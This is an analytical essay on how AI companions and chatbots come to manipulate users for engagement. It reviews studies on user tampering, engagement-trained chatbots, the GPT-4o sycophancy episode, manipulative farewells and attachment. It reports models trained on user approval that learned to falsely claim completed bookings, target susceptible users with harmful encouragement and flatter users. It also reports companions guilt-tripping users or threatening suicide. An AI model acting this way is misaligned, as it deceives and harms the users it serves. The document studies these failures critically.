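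Social reward hacking covers more than wireheading a user. For example, a chatbot that coaxes out secrets because disclosures earn reward is engaged in social reward hacking even if the user feels uneasy throughout and never gets a false sense of being understood.

### An invented example

Take an invented case in which a companion chatbot can treat a lonely user in one of two ways. It can help, by talking through the problem and suggesting whom to call, or it can soothe, by agreeing and sympathising for as long as the user likes. If the chance of a return visit after each conversation is *p*, the expected number of conversations, counting the first, is

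1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 / (1 − *p*).

| | Minutes per conversation | Benefit per conversation | Chance of return | Expected conversations | Expected minutes | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| Soothe | 40 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 400 | 0 |

An optimiser that gets one point per minute of conversation picks soothing users over helping them, because soothing earns 400 points and helping earns 40. Longer conversations account for a factor of two in that difference, and return visits for a factor of five. Some of the users whom the chatbot helped may have stayed away because they no longer needed it, but their absence still lowers the reward.

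If the designers reward benefit alone, the optimiser picks helping, which produces 6 units of benefit against 0 for soothing. Rewarding a mixture of benefit and minutes is less reliable. Suppose each unit of benefit earns *w* points on top of the points for minutes. Helping then earns 40 + 6*w* and soothing still earns 400, so helping wins only if *w* is above 60, which means a unit of benefit has to count for more than an hour of conversation. An optimiser that considers one conversation at a time compares 20 + 3*w* for helping with 40 for soothing, and switches to helping once *w* passes about 6.7. With *w* = 10, this optimiser helps, but one that also counts later visits soothes, because most of the advantage of soothing comes from those visits.

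The example assumes that what helps people is worse at bringing them back. If users who were helped returned 95% of the time, helping would also produce 20 / (1 − 0.95) = 400 minutes, and the conflict would disappear. How often real users return to what helps them has to be measured. Designers also can't simply reward benefit, because it is much harder to measure than minutes.

### Changing the user

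The user in this example has fixed habits, but Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied users whose interests change in response to the articles and posts that software chooses for their news or social media feeds. They call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates people's opinions through its recommendations to get more engagement from them later.

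Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and Hutter. One path runs from a recommendation to a click on it, and another runs from the recommendation to the user's interests and then to later clicks. If the system can gain reward along the second path, it can learn to tamper, though it need not. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that it does tamper if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect people's interests.

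They tested this in a simulation. The system picked 30 articles in a row for one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded when the user clicked. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. They also built in an effect that some studies of social media have found, in which articles from the other side make people more partisan. This raised a user's chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75%.

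With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political views. It spent the second quarter mostly recommending right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked, and the second half recommending left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, it recommended what they already liked, because nothing it could show them would make them click more.

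The detour gained very little, since a crude rule that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source collected a similar reward. The gain was small because a strongly left-wing user who sees only left-wing articles already clicks about 12 of the 30. Even if the detour raised that user's chance of clicking to 75%, the second half of the session would yield about 11 clicks, plus a few from the first half. Training still arrived at the polarising strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. Because they wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, the result shows that such a system will find and use an effect of this kind, but not how strong the effect is in real feeds.

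They also object to treating user tampering as a form of reward tampering, because the reward rule, such as one point per click, stays the same and the user is part of the system's environment. Several repairs for reward tampering therefore fail. A current-reward agent evaluates the future by today's rule, but a polarised user clicks more and so still earns it more points under that rule. Designers could instead reward the system according to a prediction of what the user as they are today would click. But someone who then became interested in politics on their own would keep getting the old recommendations. To avoid this, designers would need to separate changes the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which models of changing preferences attempt to do.

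On this argument, calling the user part of the reward channel is slightly imprecise when the reward is clicks or minutes of use. The description fits ratings better, because a chatbot that changes how users rate it is tampering with its feedback.

### Rewarding engagement in training

Companies can end up with something like the soothing chatbot by rewarding engagement during training, using engagement to choose between finished versions, training on users' approval, or designing the chatbot by hand to keep people talking. The public evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

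Companies have rewarded engagement. An early example is Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an attempt to make its chatbots hold people's attention for longer. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from ordinary use and labelled a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. They then trained a small reward model to predict that label. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one that scored highest. The company used these scores only to select replies and did not train the chatbot on them.

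In the main experiment, new users spent thirty days with one of three filters or with none. The first filter predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The table gives the changes relative to no filter.

| What the filter predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
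|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would have stayed without a filter, about 13 would have stayed with the best one. The filter that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, whereas soothing increased both in the invented example. The filter that screened out replies people disliked kept more users than the one that aimed at longer conversations, which suggests that part of the gain came from better replies and not from any hold over the user. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off, so the trial can't show which explanation is right.

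Two side results show that these proxies are only loosely related. An extra second of delay before each reply shortened conversations by about 3%, although the replies were no worse. A filter that predicted which replies would get the top rating of four stars made no clear difference to conversation length, perhaps partly because 84% of all ratings were already four stars. The figures also need some caution, because the abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, while the largest gain in the results is about 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot. The draft also still has the letter X in place of a number in a few places.

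Meta has since described a much larger effort. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on fifteen generations of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers write that their models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics", though their method was less direct than this suggests. A model can't learn from a week's engagement reply by reply, so their main reward came from a reward model built on trained annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. They also trained models to predict what real users would do, but found user behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward. They used two of these predictions to help select training examples: whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

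Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, also explicitly optimised it for engagement.

### Choosing versions by product tests

A company that never rewards engagement in training can still select for it through A/B tests. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a random group of users, leaves another group on the old one, and compares how much the two groups use the product. If it keeps the version that people use more each time, engagement rises from version to version.

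Meta did both. Nie and colleagues tested each new model for a week, typically by comparing 10% of users who had it with another 10% who didn't. They measured breadth, the share of periods in that week in which the average user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among those who engaged. Seven of the eight models they released between July 2024 and April 2025 did better than the previous version, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

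The twelfth generation was the exception, and a textbook case of Goodhart's law. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. The new version also used far more emojis. But breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that they had pushed the score beyond the range where it was reliable, and decided to keep that rate below 65% in future.

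They could catch this because they measured engagement as well as its proxy. To catch a gap between engagement and what is good for users, they would need to measure what is good for users too. The other metrics they list describe the replies, such as their length, tone and refusals. Some of these improved in ways users presumably welcomed. Early versions broke their character's instructions in 26.6% of test replies, and a later one did so in only 5.8%. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which might mean the replies became kinder or more flattering.

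Averages also don't show whose use increased. Depth could rise by 18% because everyone used the characters 18% more, or because 2% of users increased their use tenfold while everyone else's stayed the same (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18). Nothing suggests that the second happened at Meta, but a company that looked only at the average would not notice if it did.

Product tests also measure effects over a longer period than the training does. Meta trained its models on single replies, with the conversation up to that point fixed, and such training doesn't reward a model for building a habit in users that brings them back the next week. A week-long test does count those later visits. If one version happened to be more habit-forming than another, it would do better in the test, and the company would use conversations with that version to train the next. The company's release process could therefore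 be the far-sighted optimiser in the invented example, even if the model only learns from one reply at a time.

### Training on approval

A thumbs-up looks like a safer reward than minutes of use because the user has to judge the reply, but some people may approve of things that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens in that case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. Other language models played these users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the approved conversations and away from the rest, then repeated the cycle with the new model.

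They ran this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles:

- In therapy-style chats, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
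- In conversations about whether to try something harmful for the first time, users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In conversations about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with users, including those with extreme views.

All the simulated users in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, so the model unsurprisingly learned it. The more important test was a version of the therapy chats in which only 2% of users rewarded it. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues found the same when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the model could use other cues.

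Some invented numbers show why a small minority is enough. Say that encouragement earns 1 from susceptible users and 0 from everyone else, while good advice earns 0.2 and 0.8. A model that has to treat everyone alike does far better with good advice:

- encouragement for all: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02
- advice for all: 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.788
- encouragement for the 2%, advice for the rest: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.804

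A model that can tell the groups apart gains a further 0.016 by treating them differently. That gain shrinks as the susceptible group gets smaller but never falls to zero, so the policy that earns the most reward always includes the manipulation. The average rating barely changes, and the great majority of users would truthfully report that the chatbot gives sensible advice.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The experimenters also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking service, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxic language mostly failed to reveal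 the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on these tests. When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, a model from a similar run usually justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

These experiments used simulated people set up to reward bad behaviour, so they show what training does if such users exist, but can't show how many there are or how strongly they would respond. Williams and colleagues concede that one of the settings, the advice about trying something harmful, is unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly because it would have been costly and ethically doubtful. As evidence from real people, they cite work by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on annotators' ratings led models to mislead those annotators about whether answers were correct.

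They also explain why feedback from users is riskier than feedback from paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. It can also tailor its tricks to users, based on what they say about themselves. By this reasoning, Meta's reliance on annotators gives some protection against the targeting of individual users, but not against replies that most people like and don't benefit from.

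### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar but milder happened with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

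The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery they caused.

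OpenAI's account is clearer about why it released the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI writes that it chose to rely on the favourable results instead. So approval affected the outcome twice, first as part of the reward and then as a reason to release the model. An A/B test of whether users like a model is a poor check for this problem, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on it.

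A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Asking people after a month whether the advice was good might well expose flattery, but measuring whether they still use the product could make things worse. In the invented example, soothing beats helping by two to one over a single conversation and by ten to one in the long run.

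Although ChatGPT is not sold as a companion, OpenAI says one of its main lessons was that many people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. The company also says it will now treat personality problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

### Design by hand

Developers can also deliberately design a companion to retain users, without relying on an optimiser. Kirk and colleagues warn of "dark AI", a term modelled on "dark patterns", the manipulative designs some apps use to steer people's choices. They quote the chief executive of the companion app Replika, who asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with something "always there for you, that never criticises you". They also cite a report that Replika's chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. The quotation suggests that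 the company regards attachment as a success, but it doesn't show what anyone at Replika instructed the chatbots to do. They could have picked up pleas not to leave from their training data.

Some chatbot behaviors result from documented design decisions. Knox and colleagues cite press reports that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that xAI released a companion character that pushes flirtatious, sexually explicit role-play. Meta's engineers also let their AI characters send unrequested pictures whenever the model determines that one would enrich the conversation. Nie and colleagues describe this feature as the main driver of engagement in the version that introduced it. That version, which included other improvements, raised breadth by 2.1%. Sending an unrequested picture is hardly sinister, but it is a clear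 case of people adding a feature because it keeps users engaged.

A well-meaning designer may also produce the soothing chatbot. Knox and colleagues say one possible cause of harm is a design that gives people whatever they want at the moment, which they compare to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. They present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test. Deliberate manipulation has the weakest public evidence of the four ways, mostly because it depends on intentions that companies have no reason to publish.

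### What outsiders can see

Most of what is known about these methods comes from companies that chose to write about them. Chai and Meta published their results as successes, and OpenAI explained itself after a public failure. Nie and colleagues, who work in the industry, say that the development of conversational AI "remains largely opaque". Even their own report omits details, such as whether their definition of depth counts minutes, messages or something else. For most companion apps, outsiders don't know what the training rewards, which metrics the company uses to decide whether to release a new version, or whether anyone checks those metrics against how users are doing.

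They can't work this out from the chatbot's behaviour either. A companion that flatters its users might have learned to do so from a reward for engagement or from thumbs-up ratings. It might equally be the version that won a product test, or somebody might have written flattery into its instructions. Usage figures don't settle the question either. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend on average four times as long with the characters on Character.AI, a large companion platform, as with ChatGPT. Training to increase time spent could explain the difference, but it could also be that Character.AI attracts people who want a long conversation, while many ChatGPT users want a quick answer.

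## Do users come to want AI companions more while enjoying them less?

How much people use a chatbot doesn't show how much they enjoy it, just as how often Olds's rats pressed the lever didn't show how much they enjoyed the stimulation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured wanting and liking separately in a trial with 2,028 UK adults. Over four weeks, people's enjoyment of a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot fell slightly, while their sadness at parting from it rose slightly. However, sadness at parting may not be a good measure of wanting.

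### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

The trial varied how hard a single chatbot tried to befriend people. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, which means that anyone can download it and alter its internal workings. Such a model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer, in this case the 31st:

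new numbers = old numbers + *λ* × steering vector

To find the vector, Kirk and her colleagues had language models write roughly 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, with humour, displays of emotion, personal disclosures or claims of lived experience, and the other was cold and formal. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. The multiplier *λ* controls how much of the vector is added or subtracted. The trial used five settings: −1 (the coldest), −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1 (the warmest).

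The researchers steered the model rather than simply instructing it to be friendly, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In one test, simulated users asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models that had only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose in step with the steering setting, and the replies stayed coherent. But the model's score on sycophancy tests also rose, from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too.

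The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomised whether people discussed their own emotional lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants were paid to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, and about 90% of them stayed to the end. To measure liking, the researchers asked participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. As a proxy for wanting, they asked participants each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

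### What changed

The table compares the warm settings (above 0) with the cold ones (below 0). All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.4 | Warm fell 0.17 per session; cold rose 0.19 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (no clear difference) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 a week, and faster in warmer settings |
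| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 a week, and faster in warmer settings |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points. Enjoyment of the warm versions fell by about 3.2 points out of 100, while enjoyment of the cold versions rose by about 3.6, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. This matters for how companies train chatbots, because a developer who collects ratings after only one conversation will record the 11-point advantage and miss its decline.

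Enjoyment often fades as people grow attached, including in good marriages. Kirk and colleagues consider this explanation but reply that the sense of being understood should deepen in a healthy relationship, whereas it declined in their study. Their reply is partly convincing, but on average over the month, people with a warm chatbot still felt considerably more understood than people with a cold one, so the feeling had weakened but not disappeared.

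Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off somewhat. With addictive drugs, by contrast, larger doses typically deepen dependence. The researchers compare their result to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. The result suggests that a company that adjusted warmth by user ratings would settle on a moderate setting rather than the warmest one. In this trial, that moderate setting also produced the most attachment. Based on another model's scores for 100 chatbots, the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of 0.28.

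The trial also tested behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that they were about to shut down the servers, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of the single-session group, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Within the main trial, the rate did not differ clearly between warm and cold settings on average, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of those who did so came away with worse feelings towards it, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings.

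### No measurable effect on health

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold settings was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). A rise of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about two places.

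The intervals are narrow enough to make this null result informative. On average, a warm chatbot made people neither noticeably healthier nor noticeably less healthy than a cold one did. But the result applies only to the general population using a chatbot for ten minutes a day or less over one month. It doesn't show what several hours a day would do, and a large effect on a few people might not show up in the average.

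Immediately after a conversation, people felt slightly better with the warm versions than with the cold ones, by 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the weeks. A brief improvement in mood with no lasting benefit is consistent with hollow satisfaction, but few people would call ten minutes of light television wireheading, and it would be expected to have the same effect.

Discussing their emotional lives for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed policy had improved and those who discussed their emotional lives had not changed. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. This explanation also relies on the non-randomised comparison with the single-session group.

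### How many "dependent" users would chance produce?

Averages can hide people who move in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends in liking and in sadness at parting, and grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell. In 23.0% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

This percentage needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If nothing real had changed and each trend was equally likely to go up or down, a quarter of the participants would fall into each of the four groups. A fairer comparison uses how common each trend was. Sadness rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 0.682 × 0.411 = 28.0% of people would show both.

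| Trends over the month | Observed | Expected if the trends were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Liking and sadness both rose | 45.2% | 40.2% |
| Sadness rose, liking fell | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| Liking rose, sadness fell | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Both fell | 18.1% | 13.1% |

People who came to enjoy the chatbot more also tended to become sadder at parting from it, as one would expect with any pleasant activity. The worrying combination, in which people enjoy the chatbot less but become sadder at parting from it, was therefore rarer than it would have been if the two trends were unrelated.

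Each person's trend in sadness is also estimated from only four answers to one question. With so little data, the statistical model pulls each estimate towards the group's average trend, which was upward. Someone whose answers showed no clear direction would therefore tend to be counted as having rising sadness.

Chance is less likely to explain a difference between randomised groups, since noise affects them all alike. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed rising sadness with falling liking. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies rates of about 25% for the warm chatbot and 21% for the cold one. The researchers also compared people who had a warm chatbot and emotional conversations with people who had a cold one and talked about policy. They found one extra case for every 11 people, or rates of about 27% and 18%. The second difference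 is statistically solid. The first is borderline, with a *p*-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

Even if the difference in these rates is reliable, it doesn't mean that one person in 11 became dependent, because the main analysis counts only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point counts the same as someone with large changes in both. The researchers also ran checks on the size of the trends. Average liking fell slightly with the warm versions and rose slightly with the cold ones, so a small shift shared by many people could have changed some of their trends from rising to falling, or the reverse.

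### Is sadness at parting a kind of wanting?

Sadness that something is over is often a sign of having enjoyed it, so it does not show that wanting has separated from liking. The trial could not observe the cue-driven urge that Robinson and Berridge call wanting, because the sessions were scheduled and the researchers paid people to attend. A more direct test would give participants free access to the chatbot afterwards, count how often they opened it, and still ask them to rate each conversation.

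The timing of the increase raises another doubt. Most of the increase came in the fourth week, when the Friday question about sadness referred to losing the chatbot permanently. In the first three weeks, it had referred only to a weekend's break. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the approaching end of the study rather than a bond that had been growing all month. This doesn't explain why sadness rose faster in the warmer settings, but that difference was only a few points.

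People's stated intentions are better evidence of wanting because they concern seeking the experience out, though they don't show what people actually did. After a month with a warm chatbot, people rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had used a cold one, adjusting for their initial answers. A single session produced no such difference a month later.

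The trial is also limited by its model, which was older and far smaller than the leading systems of its time. Users might stay interested in a more capable chatbot for longer, so liking would fall more slowly, or they might form stronger bonds with it. The trial gives no way to predict which.

Warm chatbots do become somewhat less enjoyable while interest in AI companionship grows, but the trial does not establish a general split between wanting and liking. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who did experience this split. They were anxious whenever they were offline and missed their AI boyfriend, but felt bad while chatting because he was fake. It's unknown how common this is among heavy users.

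### Companions that resist a goodbye

People can also stay in a conversation that they neither enjoy nor wanted to continue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave.

They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among conversations with the most messages. A farewell therefore clearly signals to an app that an engaged user is about to leave.

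Next they tested six widely used companion apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and said goodbye. The companions replied to 37% of the 1,200 farewells with an emotionally manipulative message. Some appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"). Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the companion had just taken, or used metaphors of physically holding the user back. The conversations were short, so these replies can't have depended on a long shared history.

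The researchers then compared such replies with ordinary ones in controlled chat experiments with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending messages, by up to 14 times. That is probably a large multiple of a small number, since most people write little after saying goodbye. The researchers found that curiosity and anger explained the increase, but enjoyment did not. This finding is weaker because it relies on statistical links between what people reported feeling and how long they stayed.

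When a user stays to argue with a clingy chatbot, the company's app records more messages and more minutes, but the user doesn't feel any better understood. The user therefore isn't being wireheaded in the sense defined earlier. If the app is optimised for minutes, time spent on this argument counts the same as time spent on a conversation the user wanted to continue.

The tactic can also hurt the company. In the final experiment, people who received manipulative farewells were more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A company that ran its product tests for long enough might therefore drop the guilt trips voluntarily, but it would have less reason to drop the curiosity hooks, which seem to annoy people less.

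Real relationships with companions can involve much stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between ages 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study doesn't depend on memory alone. Participants described companions that coaxed them into talking longer, claimed to need their care, and pushed the relationship forward faster than they wanted. Some companions started unwanted sexual exchanges or begged to be loved, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

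The study had sixteen volunteers, most of them recruited online, so it can show that such things happen but not how often. Chen and Hiniker attribute the behaviour to companies that profit when users invest in a relationship, and propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for it. Companies do have this motive, but the companions may have picked up the behaviour from their training data, as may also be true of Replika's reported pleas not to delete the app.

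### Grief after an update

When a company changes a companion overnight, users' reactions give some idea of how attached they were. The best-studied case began in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". The following month, after protests, the company let longer-standing users restore their old companion.

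De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, surveyed active Replika users and found that they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. That comparison is based on 101 people recruited from Reddit forums about Replika, so it describes enthusiasts. Users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports from the same research that users expected to mourn a companion more than a favourite app, brand or car, and that only the death of a beloved pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing the companion, which makes it harder to attribute their reaction to ordinary annoyance at a worse product.

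A later study compared the Replika update with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025, after which many users found ChatGPT colder. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that De Freitas and others classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

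These are percentages of posts, and the people who post after an unpopular update are not a random sample of users. De Freitas expects the average user to react in the same direction but less strongly. The wording of a post also isn't enough to diagnose the person who wrote it.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same reaction across 30 changes on 19 platforms, including complete shutdowns. Users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling immediately after the changes, and several of these increases were larger when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. However, apart from changes that cut off access to a companion altogether, the study included only those with documented evidence that users had reacted badly. This selection makes the average reaction look stronger than it would across all updates, but it has less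 effect on the comparison between milder and more severe changes.

The grief shows that some users were strongly attached, but it is little evidence of whether they had come to want the companion more while enjoying it less. Most of them seem to have enjoyed the companion they lost. De Freitas sees nothing wrong with attachment to an AI in itself, and thinks it can make people more resilient. He worries that a company can hurt its users by changing a product. That harm is real, but it comes from losing the companion rather than from having had one.

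### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies establish neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers accept that people form bonds that matter to them, but say these bonds vary widely and don't follow a single path from affection to disorder.

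Their standard for attachment comes from the psychology of close relationships. An attached person wants to stay near someone, turns to them in distress, is distressed by separation, and uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world. The research on updates and the Kirk trial provide evidence of distress at separation, and many users clearly turn to companions for comfort. Evidence that companions serve as a secure base is much weaker. That function may matter most for the user's good, because it helps people return to the rest of their lives. De Freitas points out that a companion undermines it by making people feel guilty for leaving.

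The reviewers count chatbot use as addiction only when people lose control over it, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm. Heavy use or reliance on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough. The Kirk trial couldn't have detected addiction in this sense because its sessions lasted ten minutes or less.

Other researchers think the case for addiction is already strong. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish addiction to role-play, to companionship and to endless questions and answers. According to Cohen, in *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, the researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted or feared they soon would be. Many described losing sleep, neglecting work or relapsing after trying to stop. One user kept deleting the app and downloading it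 again, and said AI chats were now the only thing they found exciting. This user had lost control but showed no sign of enjoying the chats less. Because the researchers selected posts about addiction, the study can't show how common the problem is.

Larger collections of posts have the same difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues began with 248,830 posts and inferred signs of addiction from users' descriptions. They linked disruption of daily life more often to companions acting as coaches or guardians than to those acting as romantic partners. If that holds up, the most intimate companions may not be the ones that interfere most with people's lives. But it's unclear from the posts whether users' lives were already disrupted before they turned to a coach.

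Part of the dispute is over what counts as addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, another review, likens the anger and grief after Replika's update to withdrawal, while De Freitas and colleagues see the same reactions as mourning. Distress after a loss can't show which reading is right, because a widow and a smoker who has just quit may both be irritable and sleepless. As *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes, there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and researchers have borrowed their criteria from gambling, gaming and internet use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may not separate emotional dependence from finding a tool useful. The Kirk trial's measure of reliance has this weakness, since it combines wanting to discuss one's problems with the chatbot and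 having used information it provided.

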